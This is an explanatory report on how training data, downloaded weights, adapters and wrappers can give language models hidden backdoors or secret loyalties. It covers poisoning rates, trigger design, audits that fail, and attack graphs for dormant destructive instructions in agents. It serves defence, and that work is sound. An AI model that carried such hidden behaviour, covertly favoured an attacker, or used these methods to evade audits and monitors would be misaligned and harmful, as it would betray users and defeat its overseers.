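# Building trustworthy AI models from ingredients that may be compromised

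## What a language model is built from, and how hidden behaviour gets in

A language model is a program that continues text. Given some words, it computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next, picks one, and repeats. A very large set of numbers, called the weights, determines those probabilities. A training program, rather than an engineer, sets the weights by adjusting them repeatedly until the model's predictions fit a body of examples.

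The builder is the person or organisation that assembles a model and answers for it. Hardly any builders make all the parts themselves. They use text from the web, weights trained by another firm, conversations written by another model, and software written by strangers. Each ingredient has a supplier, who may be dishonest or may not know that someone else has tampered with it. A bad ingredient can give the finished model behaviour that the builder did not choose and will not see in ordinary use. The builder may hope to remove this behaviour by training the model further on clean data, without ever learning what the behaviour was. Whether this is likely to work depends partly on how the behaviour got in.

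### How training proceeds

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data. The training program runs the model on trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code, and adjusts its weights so that each actual next token becomes more probable. Supervised fine-tuning continues this training on a much smaller set of examples, each pairing a request with the answer the model should give. In preference training, the builder supplies two answers to the same request, and the training program adjusts the weights to favour the better one. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a scorer rates the attempts, and the training program makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The scorer can be a program that checks the result or a "reward model", which *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes as a separate model that learns from human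 rankings to predict what people will prefer. All the stages after pretraining are together called post-training.

*Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) documents every stage of a 16-billion-weight model from the chip maker AMD, which gives a sense of the amounts involved.

| Stage | Amount | Main outside source |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 7.1 trillion tokens | NVIDIA's Nemotron collections and other open sets of web text, mathematics and code |
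| Further pretraining on selected and long documents | about 100 billion tokens, then about 214 billion | Dolma 3 mixtures from the Olmo project |
| Supervised fine-tuning | about 2.9 million examples | data sets from Olmo and NVIDIA |
| Preference training | 150,000 pairs | an Olmo data set of answers by two Qwen models |
| Reinforcement learning | 29,800 prompts in the first of two steps | an Olmo data set |

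Every item in the table has an outside supplier, even though Liu and colleagues describe the model as trained entirely from scratch. Their description is correct in the usual sense, since they did not start from anyone else's weights.

### The ingredients

Pretraining text goes in first, and nobody reads all of it. One person reading 250 words a minute without sleep would need about 40,000 years to read 7.1 trillion tokens. Anyone who can publish a web page or a public code repository may be able to add a little. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) cites a 2025 case in which a lone security researcher, using the name Pliny the Liberator, planted text in public repositories. DeepSeek R1 was trained on this text, which users could then exploit to get past the model's safety guardrails.

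Many builders skip pretraining and download base weights, the numbers that make up a model somebody else has pretrained. The main place to get them is Hugging Face, a public platform that hosts more than two million models, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025). It is getting harder to find out what went into the models people download. The share of downloads going to models that disclose available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

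Starting from a third party's model is ordinary practice. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, give the example of Composer 2, a coding model that the software firm Cursor built from Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the team picked Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion weights, for how efficiently it would run and for its results on internal tests of how well it predicted Cursor's own code, what it knew about coding and how well it kept track of state. The team then continued pretraining on a mixture dominated by code, fine-tuned briefly on coding tasks, and ran reinforcement learning at large scale in simulated Cursor sessions. The selection criteria were sensible for a coding model, but a copy of the same weights with hidden behaviour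 could have met all of them.

In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, the Kimi team congratulated Cursor and described an authorised commercial partnership, in which Cursor reached the model through another supplier, the hosting company Fireworks AI. The successor, Composer 2.5, started from the same weights, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Any flaw in those weights could therefore have reached both products. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the coding tool has since become Grok Build.

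The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint investigation with another committee of the US House of Representatives, examined Airbnb and DoorDash as well as Anysphere, the company behind Cursor. The investigation focuses on Chinese suppliers and its conclusions are political, but its practical observation applies to weights from anywhere. A firm can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and pass it on inside other products without disclosing where it came from. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, declines to treat national origin as evidence at all, because so many people besides the original developer can alter a model before it reaches the builder. That seems the better starting point for someone checking a particular file.

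The next ingredient is post-training data, which consists of worked examples, preference pairs and prompts for reinforcement learning. These data sets are small compared with the pretraining text, so a single supplier can provide all the data for a training stage. For example, all 150,000 of Instella-MoE's preference pairs came from one data set.

A builder may also add an adapter, a small file of weight changes applied on top of the base weights to alter the model's behaviour, such as by suiting it to one subject. Longpre and colleagues describe a growing layer of intermediaries between the original developers and the users. Some make adapters, some fine-tune models, and some quantise them, which means storing the weights at lower precision so that the model runs on cheaper machines. Several intermediaries may have modified a model before a builder downloads it.

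Text generated by other models now appears at almost every stage. In the preference pairs just mentioned, a Qwen model with 32 billion weights generated the better answer and one with 0.6 billion generated the worse. A model can also influence another by helping to select its training data, without generating any of the text. For the last phase of fine-tuning, Liu and colleagues used a judge model to grade Instella-MoE's answers and describe training data that would correct its mistakes. A larger model turned those descriptions into search queries, which were used to select about half of the mathematics and coding examples in that phase. If someone had tampered with the judge, the selection could have been skewed even if every individual example was sound.

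Every stage of building a model uses code and tools. The AMD team used two open-source training frameworks, Primus and Miles, and took its tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, from DeepSeek. Unlike text, code runs on the builder's machines, so a compromised package could change the data or the weights directly.

### Poisoning, backdoors and triggers

Poisoning means placing chosen examples in the training data to change what a model learns. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger, which is a particular input or situation, is present. The idea goes back to *BadNets*, in which Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) poisoned an image classifier's training data so that it read a stop sign with a particular sticker on it as a speed limit sign. The classifier's accuracy on images without the sticker fell by less than one percentage point.

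It helps to write this down as a conditional policy. Let x stand for everything the model receives, y for its output, and T(x) for a test that equals 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it is absent. A backdoored model follows one of two probability distributions over outputs:

p(y | x) = p_attack(y | x) if T(x) = 1

p(y | x) = p_normal(y | x) if T(x) = 0

The attacker wants the first line to work reliably, the second to match what an honest model would do, and T(x) to equal 1 by accident as rarely as possible. Gu and colleagues point out that the user usually fixes the network's architecture, so the attacker cannot add a second network to detect stickers. The same weights that perform the model's normal task must also compute T.

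Matsuoka generalises the formula so that the test can depend on the model's surroundings and stored memory as well as on the current message. A trigger can then be a rare string of characters, two or three ordinary technical terms appearing together, a date, a sign that the model is running inside a particular organisation, the contents of a web page that the model fetches, or something that builds up over several turns of a conversation.

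### Measuring a backdoor

Testers measure the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's behaviour, and the false triggering rate, which is the share of untriggered inputs that produce it.

Suppose a tester prepares 100 coding tasks in two versions, identical except that one contains the trigger, and runs the model once on each version. The model issues the attacker's command on 20 of the triggered inputs and none of the untriggered ones. The attack success rate is therefore 20%, and the false triggering rate is 0%. Because the two versions differ only in the trigger, the tester can attribute the difference in results to the trigger rather than to differences between tasks. Zhan and colleagues used a similar design and got exactly these figures for a model of seven billion weights that they had backdoored themselves and then fine-tuned on clean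 data.

With 100 inputs, these rates are fairly rough estimates. At 95% confidence, twenty successes are compatible with a true success rate of about 13% to 29%, and zero false alarms with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. An attack with a 20% success rate can still be effective if the attacker can repeat it. In ten independent tries, the probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

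A more awkward limitation is that only someone who knows the trigger can prepare the triggered versions. A builder who has just downloaded some weights can run only the untriggered half of the test, and an honest model would also score 0% on that half.

### Where hidden behaviour can live

A model can learn hidden behaviour from poisoned examples in its pretraining text, fine-tuning set or preference pairs, and the supplier of the data may not know about them. Banerjee and Aarne contrast this with ordinary software, where a developer writes explicit instructions and a security tool can flag a suspicious change to them. In a trained model, the effect of the poison is mixed in with everything else the model learned, so there is no explicit instruction to flag.

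Someone can also write the behaviour directly into the weights. Gu and colleagues allowed for an attacker who sets the weights by hand, and Matsuoka adds several later points of entry, including adapters, edited copies of a model, and merges, which combine the weights of several models into one. There may then be no poisoned example for a data screen to catch. For a builder who starts from downloaded weights, this is mostly the same as data poisoning, since the builder receives only the weights and not any poisoned examples used to train them.

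Hidden behaviour can also sit in the files and settings around the weights, even when the weights themselves are clean. Most products wrap the model in a harness, the software that gives it instructions, memory, tools and permission to act. A stored memory, a start-up prompt, a tool description, a plugin or the code that loads the model can each carry a dormant instruction. To a user, the result may look exactly like a backdoor in the weights. Matsuoka insists on distinguishing the two because they need different evidence and different remedies. Inspecting the weights will not reveal a malicious plugin, and replacing them will not remove it.

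### Why average scores miss it

Builders normally judge a model by its average score on a set of test questions. If a share r of the questions contains the trigger, the score is

(1 − r) × (score on normal questions) + r × (score on triggered questions).

For almost any trigger an attacker would choose, r is zero and the second term drops out. Even if one question in 10,000 contained the trigger and the model failed it, the average would fall by only a hundredth of a percentage point. In the setting Gu and colleagues analysed, the user accepts a model if its accuracy on held-out examples reaches some threshold, and the attacker's first aim is to deliver a model that reaches it. Zhan and colleagues produced two backdoored versions of the same model that each solved 9% of a standard set of 300 programming tasks, but one showed the attacker's behaviour on 20% of triggered inputs and the other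 on 76%.

Inserting a backdoor can make a model noticeably worse at ordinary tasks. When the same researchers inserted theirs into a larger model, with 30 billion weights, the share of programming tasks it solved fell from 33.7% to 6.7%. Anyone with trustworthy figures for the original would have noticed the drop, but a builder who has only the altered copy sees a model that is poor at programming, which could have many innocent explanations.

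Average scores are no better at revealing behaviour written directly into the weights, because the same calculation applies. Behaviour carried by surrounding files, such as a plugin or stored memory, can be even easier to miss, because those files are absent if the builder tests the weights alone. Matsuoka concludes that testing a model in a chat window cannot certify how it will behave inside a different harness. Adding likely triggers to the test set would raise r, but there are too many possible triggers to test them all. If the trigger is three particular words together, a vocabulary of 50,000 words gives about 20 trillion combinations.

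## Working out the combined risk of several untrusted ingredients

Nobody can test a model for every trigger, so a builder has to decide which kinds of tampering deserve the most effort. A good first step is to list who could have had access to each ingredient and what they might want the finished model to do.

### Who can reach what

| Who | What they can reach | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger posting on the web | Pretraining text, and user feedback if the builder trains on it | No control over whether the text gets through filtering or affects the model |
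| An uploader to a model hub | Weights, adapters, converted copies, and the scripts and settings packaged with them | The builder has to choose that upload |
| A data contractor | Worked examples, preference pairs and ratings | Usually handles only part of the data |
| An insider | Post-training data, data filters and saved weights | Prosecution, access logs and colleagues |
| A state | All of the above, by intrusion or by recruiting insiders | Diplomatic costs and retaliation |

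Banerjee and Aarne describe an outsider's attack on pretraining data as "spray and pray". An insider can do better by reading the company's filters and writing poisoned data that passes them. They also think companies probably vet post-training data less strictly than web text, because companies expect attacks from the public more than from their own staff.

The paper has no separate category for contractors. It says that poisoning most post-training data takes inside access, since the data comes from private sources. But a contractor who writes the data can already poison it, so it seems sensible to treat contractors much like insiders.

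Banerjee and Aarne rate states as the most likely attackers and insiders as moderately likely. A later essay, *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, predicts that several states will have covert insiders at the leading AI companies by the time those companies automate their research. Banerjee and Aarne also list terrorist groups and misaligned AI agents. They expect terrorist groups to manage only crude attacks, such as poisoning public data, and say misaligned agents might tamper with the training of their successors. They leave out ordinary criminals because they think ransomware and theft pay better.

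This ranking is for companies that build the most advanced models and may not suit a small firm that downloads add-ons. Matsuoka cites a survey of 98,380 public "skills", which are packages of instructions and code for AI agents (models that can use tools). The survey confirmed that 157 were malicious, including some that stole data, and attributed more than half of the 157 to a single actor impersonating known brands.

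### From sabotage to secret loyalties

Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks by what the attacker wants. Sabotage makes a model less capable or more expensive to run. Subversion makes it serve the attacker. They distinguish three forms of subversion: a systematic political bias, a basic backdoor with a trigger, and a "secret loyalty", in which the model works towards someone's interests across many situations without needing a specific trigger.

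They consider sabotage and bias fairly easy to detect because both show up in ordinary use. Capability tests reveal sabotage, and repeated questions on political topics reveal bias. They also expect direct tampering with weights to leave clear traces, but their examples are crude changes, such as setting weights to zero. Their method is to compare the model with logged earlier versions, which a builder who has downloaded the weights from a stranger doesn't have.

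Researchers have demonstrated basic backdoors many times in the laboratory, but it is less clear whether anyone has found one in a released model. Banerjee and Aarne count the text planted for DeepSeek R1 as a real case. Matsuoka, who reviewed evidence up to 5 August 2026, found no public forensic confirmation of a learned backdoor in any released set of weights. The DeepSeek case shows that a stranger's text can reach a major model, but it is weaker evidence about what an attacker could hide in one.

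Secret loyalties exist so far in a limited form. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained Qwen models of 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights to encourage users to act on extreme views when doing so would help one particular politician. The roughly 60,000 training conversations also included similar conversations with a different politician or without the extreme views, in which the model refused. On new conversations, each model showed the loyalty about 70% of the time when it was supposed to, at most 2.5% of the time when the extreme views were absent, and at most 1% of the time when the conversation was about another politician.

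Lamerton and Roger then tried five ways of getting the models to reveal the loyalty through prompts alone. Auditors detected nothing when they knew only that a model might have a secret loyalty, or when they also knew what kind of user activated it. Each of these results is based on only 30 answers, but they were the same for every technique and every model. When the auditors knew which politician to ask about, detection rates in the three main models ranged from 0% to 17%.

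The loyalty in Lamerton and Roger's models is still closer to a backdoor with a flexible trigger than to the broad loyalty that worries Banerjee and Aarne. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* classifies loyalties by how wide a range of situations activates them and by how freely the model chooses what to do. Only a narrow range of situations activates the loyalty in Lamerton and Roger's models. Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models available when they wrote could not yet scheme for an attacker in the broad sense. The position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports that a deployed frontier model systematically consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This is favouritism, but it does not establish that the model had a hidden goal.

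### Adding up the chances

Suppose a model has n ingredients. Let pᵢ be the chance that ingredient i is bad, and mᵢ the share of bad cases that the builder's checks miss. If the builder replaces everything that fails a check with something sound, and if all these events are independent, the chance that at least one bad ingredient gets through is

P = 1 − (1 − p₁m₁)(1 − p₂m₂) … (1 − pₙmₙ).

If each of six ingredients has a 2% chance of being bad and none is checked, the probability P that at least one bad ingredient gets into the model is 1 − 0.98⁶, or 11.4%. If checks catch 80% of bad cases, each ingredient's remaining risk falls to 0.4%, and P falls to 1 − 0.996⁶, or about 2.4%.

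One unchecked ingredient can account for most of the combined risk. If a builder catches 95% of bad cases in five ingredients but has no useful check for the sixth, P is 2.5%, slightly higher than if the builder caught 80% in all six. Improving the other five checks could never bring P below 2%. For many builders, the unchecked ingredient would be the downloaded weights.

Both inputs are assumptions. The skills survey gives a rate of about 0.16% for one kind of ingredient, which is a lower bound because it counts only confirmed cases. There is no comparable figure for weights or training data. The assumption that checks catch 80% of bad cases is also doubtful. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 98 sources on attacks against AI agents and found 660 cases in which a source matched a safeguard to an attack. Only 278 of those matches (42%) came with a direct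 test, and strong protection was uncommon. If the checks caught only 40% of bad cases, P would be 7.0%.

A catch rate can also fall once attackers know about the check. Matsuoka cites an experiment on twelve defences against malicious prompts. Many of the defences were originally reported to stop almost all attacks, but attackers who adapted to them got past most of the twelve more than 90% of the time.

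### When the failures are related

Ingredients often share a supplier. Instella-MoE, the AMD model described earlier, used data from the Olmo project in four of its five training stages. A single intrusion at such a supplier could affect several ingredients.

Getting several ingredients from one supplier can lower the chance that at least one is bad but raise the chance that several are bad together. If each of six ingredients independently has a 2% chance of being bad, the chance of at least one bad ingredient is 11.4%, and the chance that two particular ingredients are both bad is 0.04%. If one supplier provides all six and they can only be bad together, both chances are 2%. The chance that two particular ingredients are both bad is then fifty times higher, which is a serious problem for a builder who uses one ingredient to check another, for example by having a supplier's model screen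 the same supplier's data.

A shared supplier can also add a risk on top of the individual ones. If there is an extra 2% chance that the supplier passes on something the builder's checks cannot detect, P rises from 2.4% to 4.3%.

Checks can share weaknesses too. Two scanners that each miss 20% of bad cases would together miss only 4% if their mistakes were independent. Now suppose that a share b of all bad cases is invisible to both. If each scanner misses a share m overall, and their other mistakes are independent, the share that both miss is

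b + (m − b)² / (1 − b).

With m at 20% and b at 10%, this comes to 11.1%, nearly three times the figure under independence.

| Checks on six ingredients, each with a 2% chance of being bad | Chance that a bad one gets through |
|---|---|
| None | 11.4% |
| One scanner that catches 80% | 2.4% |
| Two such scanners, independent | 0.5% |
| Two such scanners, with half of each one's misses in a shared blind spot | 1.3% |
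| Two such scanners with identical blind spots | 2.4% |

In the fourth row, adding more scanners with the same blind spot could never bring the risk below about 1.2%. The five techniques in Lamerton and Roger's audit, for example, look varied, but they all depend on prompting the model without knowing whom it favours, and all five failed. A builder would gain more from a different kind of check, such as screening the training data, than from a sixth technique that relies on the same kind of prompting.

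Related failures are also the reason to compare models with separate lineages and to use certificates. A certificate limits the effect of a stated number of corrupted training items, without an estimate of how likely corruption is.

### Parts that are harmful only in combination

The calculation so far treats each ingredient as either good or bad. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) studies harm that depends on two parts together. The first is a wrapper, the code that prepares the user's request for the model and formats the answer. The second is metadata, a settings file that the wrapper reads.

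The wrapper contained a hidden marker, and the metadata contained two cryptographic fingerprints, one matching the marker and one matching the wrapper as a whole. The wrapper altered the model's answer only if both fingerprints matched. The weights, the training data and the user's request stayed the same. For safety, the alteration was a visible banner or a similarly harmless change.

The experiment compared four arrangements: two clean files, a readable condition in the metadata alone, a marker in the wrapper alone, and the matched pair. Either file could trigger the change by itself, but someone inspecting that file could then see why. In the matched pair, the metadata contained only fingerprints, which look like ordinary integrity information.

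Arif and colleagues tested 15 models, including some that handle images, and the mechanism followed its rule every time. On the five models in their main comparison, the altered output appeared in 91% to 100% of cases with no defence. It still appeared in 73% to 80% with a metadata inspector, 71% to 78% with a wrapper scanner and 68% to 76% with a filter on prompts and outputs. Signing the model files but not the wrapper and metadata left the rate at 75% to 82%. The altered answers usually contained the right result. On one sentiment test, accuracy fell only from 91.3% to 90.8%.

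The exact percentages deserve some caution, because it is hard to see why signing other files would make a banner appear less often. Arif and colleagues attribute the variation to formatting, answer extraction and filtering rather than to failures of the mechanism. The wrapper contained code that rewrites answers when a condition is met, so a careful human reviewer might have questioned it. The mechanism also needs someone to supply a secret key when the program runs.

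Even so, approving each file separately is not enough. Six ingredients form 15 pairs, and if each pair had an independent 0.1% chance of being harmful in combination, P in the earlier example would rise from 2.4% to 3.8%. The number of possible combinations grows quickly if three or more parts can interact. Model weights can also be part of a harmful combination. Matsuoka describes a hybrid in which stored context completes a weak tendency in the model, and adapters raise the same issue because their weight changes add together.

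The practical answer is to test the assembled system and prevent later changes to it. Arif and colleagues point out that signing the whole bundle, including the wrapper and metadata, and verifying it when the model runs would block changes made after signing. Signing would not help if the signed version was already malicious.

### Blocking every route

A builder who cannot rule out a hidden rule can still try to stop it from causing serious harm. Matsuoka analyses this with an attack graph, which lists the conditions an attack needs and the ways it can meet them. In the scenario, many deployed agents carry the same dormant instruction to destroy data. It is named "Order 66" after an order in *Star Wars* that turns a trusted army on its commanders.

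Every route needs all six of these conditions:

- I: a malicious rule is present somewhere in the system.
- D: the rule stays dormant until the attacker needs it.
- T: something activates it.
- A: the agent has the authority to act.
- W: an important target is within that authority.
- U: containment and recovery fail.

The attack must also reach many agents. A widely used release can carry the rule (R_I), or an attacker can plant it after release, for instance in shared memory (R_S). In both cases the trigger must then reach the agents (R_T). Alternatively, infected agents can pass the attack to one another (R_P). Writing C for the six shared conditions, the three routes are

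- release: C and R_I and R_T
- planting after release: C and R_S and R_T
- spread between agents: C and R_P.

A cut set is a set of conditions whose removal blocks every route. It is minimal if leaving out any member would reopen a route. Matsuoka shows that the minimal cut sets are each of the six shared conditions alone, the pair R_T and R_P, and the trio R_I, R_S and R_P.

For the pair, stopping triggers from reaching the agents removes R_T and so blocks the first two routes, but infected agents can still spread the attack. Isolating the agents from one another removes R_P and blocks the third route. Neither control is enough alone. For the trio, vetting downloaded weights is not enough either, because even a perfect check would remove only R_I, and an attacker could still plant the rule later.

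Some shared conditions are much easier to remove than others. To remove I, a builder would have to show that no hidden rule exists anywhere in the weights, memory, plugins or settings. Removing A requires a program outside the model that blocks forbidden actions. A list of permissions in the model's own instructions does not remove A, because a compromised model may ignore it. Offline backups can remove U.

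Matsuoka's graph contains no probabilities, but adding simple ones helps in choosing between cut sets. Suppose each control fails 5% of the time, independently. The pair of controls on R_T and R_P leaves a route open if either fails, which happens 9.75% of the time. A single control on A fails 5% of the time. If the builder puts controls on both A and U, an attack succeeds only if both fail, which happens 0.25% of the time. But if the agent's credentials can also delete the backups, the two failures are no longer independent, and much of that benefit disappears.

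Spread between agents has its own version of the combination problem. In an invented example, Matsuoka considers two groups. Each compromised agent in the first group compromises on average 0.75 others in its own group and 0.40 in the second. Each one in the second group compromises 0.55 in the first and 0.45 in its own. Within either group alone, the attack would die out, because each compromise leads to less than one more. Across both, it grows by about 9% per round. If a and d are the rates within the two groups, both below 1, and b and c the rates between them, early spread grows when

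bc > (1 − a)(1 − d).

Here 0.40 × 0.55 is 0.22, which exceeds 0.25 × 0.55, or about 0.14. Testing each group separately would therefore give the wrong answer.

Matsuoka found no public incident that followed the complete path from a dormant rule to destruction across many agents. Researchers or real attackers have demonstrated versions of each step, so the steps are feasible, but these demonstrations don't show how likely the full sequence is. In a partial case in July 2025, an attacker inserted an instruction to destroy local files and cloud resources into an official release of Amazon's Q coding assistant, but a syntax error in the attacker's code prevented it from running.

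## How much poisoned text it takes to corrupt pretraining

Whether a stranger can corrupt a model by posting text on the web depends on how much of that text ends up in the training data and how much is needed to teach the model a hidden rule. Researchers have mostly measured these two amounts in separate experiments, so combining the figures takes some care.

### Getting text into the training data

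Early research on poisoning generally assumed that the attacker could alter the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two ways to do it. One works on data sets that are only lists of web addresses, from which each user downloads the content. Domain names expire, and whoever buys an expired one can put new content at the old addresses. $1,000 would have bought control of at least 0.02% of the images in each of ten data sets, and 0.79% in the most exposed one. For LAION-400M and COYO-700M, $60 would have bought control of 0.01%.

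The other method works on Wikipedia. Volunteers undo most vandalism within minutes, but the site publishes regular snapshots, which copy the articles in a predictable order. If an attacker edits an article just before it is copied, the edit stays in the snapshot even after a volunteer removes it from the live site. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) cites a conservative estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. Wikipedia supplied 4.3% of the pretraining data for the first OLMo models, so the attacker could have reached about 0.28% of that data. In the newer Dolma 3 collection, Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents, so the same attack would reach about 0.004% of them.

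Carlini and colleagues warned the data sets' maintainers. Six of the ten adopted the recommended cryptographic fingerprints, which let users check that a download matches the original.

Most pretraining text comes from ordinary web pages, which an attacker can neither buy nor edit. Many of them accept comments, though. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a planted comment would survive all the steps between a web page and a training set. To avoid harming real sites, they inserted the comments into stored copies of pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The estimate is a product of three probabilities:

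P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

Comments appeared on 3.4% of about 182,000 pages. The software that extracts plain text from a page kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters used for Dolma 3. Multiplying these rates gives about 0.13% of pages on which a planted comment would get through. The filters passed 7.2% of real comments, so they were mostly removing poor pages rather than recognising planted text.

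At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the final data would have to try about 190,000 pages. Most of those pages would have no comments, so the attacker would have to post roughly 6,300 comments. The true number could be higher, since Graf and colleagues could not see which sites block automated posting. Their estimate also covers only one set of filters.

The same method ruled out advertisements as a route for poison. Common Crawl stores each page before its advertisements load, so the stored copy has empty slots in their place. Some builders have a model rewrite web text to improve its quality before training on it. Graf and colleagues also found that this rewriting removed poison meant to produce gibberish, but kept about two-thirds of the planted claims about companies and products.

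It is less clear whether planted text has ever reached a major model through training. Banerjee and Aarne's account of DeepSeek R1, described earlier, relies on one blog post, *Poison in the Pipeline* by Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025), and Pliny planted the text. The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics* reports a similar result with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max, but Pliny said that model had used its search tool to find text planted online months before. A model that reads planted text during a conversation can behave just like one that trained on it. R1 could also have found the text through search, so it seems best to treat that case as unconfirmed.

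### Why 250 documents can be enough

Zhang and colleagues tested whether poison in pretraining data still affects a finished chatbot. They pretrained models of 0.6 billion to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poison, then applied clean supervised fine-tuning and preference training. They tested four behaviours separately. Three needed a trigger: producing gibberish, repeating the text of the prompt (which may be private), and obeying harmful requests. The fourth, favouring a particular product or false claim, needed no trigger. All except obeying harmful requests measurably survived post-training. Gibberish survived even when only 0.001% of the tokens were poison.

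Zhang and colleagues expressed the poison as a share of the data. If that share determines whether an attack succeeds, large models are well protected, because poisoning 0.1% of a trillion tokens would take a billion tokens of poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) tested whether the number of poisoned documents matters instead.

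They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for making good use of a fixed computing budget, and the two smaller sizes also on half and double that amount. For each of these eight combinations of model size and data, they trained three models with 100 poisoned documents, three with 250 and three with 500. Every poisoned document contained the start of an ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens.

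To measure success, the team compared the perplexity of what each model wrote with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is. For a text of n tokens it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × the sum of log p(token | preceding text)).

A perplexity of 200 means that each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a draw from 200 equally likely ones. A rise of more than 50 counted as success because the text was then noticeably degraded. At every model size, the attack failed with 100 documents but raised perplexity by more than 200 with 250.

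The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the training data for a model with 600 million weights and 0.00016% for one with 13 billion. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest but learned the backdoor from the same number of poisoned documents.

One plausible reason the extra clean text made so little difference is that it almost never contains the trigger, so training on it does little to make the model unlearn its response to the trigger. Souly and colleagues also note that larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which may offset any dilution of the poisoned text.

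They repeated the test with a different behaviour, switching from English to German after the trigger. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, from a copy saved halfway through its original run. The share of poison varied from 0.1% to 5%, but success rates were similar after the same number of poisoned examples. Poisoned examples were less effective when many were packed into one batch (the group of examples behind a single adjustment of the weights). The team suspects that success depends on the number of separate adjustments that include some poison.

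Further clean pretraining weakened the German backdoor slowly. In one test, the team added five batches of pure poison near the end of Pythia's training and then finished the run on clean data. Each doubling of the number of clean steps lowered the attack success rate by roughly the same amount. Clean training also made the backdoor more precise. Right after poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German on strings that only resembled the trigger, but this soon stopped. Poison that enters early in pretraining may therefore be harder to notice by accident.

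Fine-tuning gave similar results. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1, a model with eight billion weights, to obey harmful requests only when a trigger was present. They mixed the poison with between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples, and this made little difference to success. The formula they fitted to the results, with k poisoned examples in a set of n, is

attack success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^k).

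According to this formula, a data set of 100,000 examples needs only three or four more poisoned examples than one of 1,000 for the same success rate. The researchers caution that other formulas could fit about as well. When they used OpenAI's public service to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German, 50 to 90 poisoned examples produced success rates above 80%, again across data sets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

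These results are for poison spread evenly through fine-tuning. When all the poison came at the start, enough clean fine-tuning afterwards brought the attack's success rate close to zero.

Souly and colleagues did not put the 72 gibberish models through realistic post-training, so the figure of 250 applies to models that are not yet finished products. They did train the German-switching models further on German questions with English answers, which almost eliminated the backdoor in Pythia. But that training directly targeted the hidden behaviour, and a builder normally doesn't know what the hidden behaviour is.

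### Poisoning an agent that runs commands

An agent that runs an attacker's commands could do much more damage than a model that outputs gibberish. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether poisoned pretraining data could produce such an agent even when post-training was clean. They trained Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text. Post-training then turned each model into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. It consisted of supervised fine-tuning on about 144,000 examples, preference training on 9,369 pairs of answers about safety, and reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks.

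The hidden behaviour was to produce a command that downloads a script from the attacker's web address and runs it. The attacker can change the script at any time, and so keeps control over what happens on the user's machine even though the behaviour stored in the weights is fixed.

The team tried two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to put somewhere the agent would read. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic". Such a path could appear naturally in a request from someone at Anthropic, so the attacker would not need to do anything after the model's release.

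They also wrote the poison in two forms. Demonstrations were transcripts in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. Declarations were ordinary-looking documents, such as change logs and forum answers, that stated the rule as fact. Both made up 0.1% of the pretraining tokens.

The team gave each finished agent about 1,000 new prompts and ran each prompt 32 times. The table shows the results for declarations after all post-training, averaged over three training runs.

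| Trigger | Model size | Prompts with at least one success in 32 tries (range over three runs) | Success per try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary path | 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6%) | 0.7% |
| Ordinary path | 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5%) | 10.9% |
| Ordinary path | 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7%) | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% (0–3.6%) | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% (0.3–9.4%) | 0.4% |
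| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% (3.8–20.0%) | 1.8% |

With the rare string, the agent issued the command on 1.8% of tries overall, and at least once in 32 tries on 10.5% of prompts. If every try had the same independent chance of success, about 44% of prompts would have had at least one success, so the successes were concentrated in a small group of prompts. Within that group, the agent issued the command on about 17% of tries. An attacker would therefore gain more from reaching many different tasks than from repeating one.

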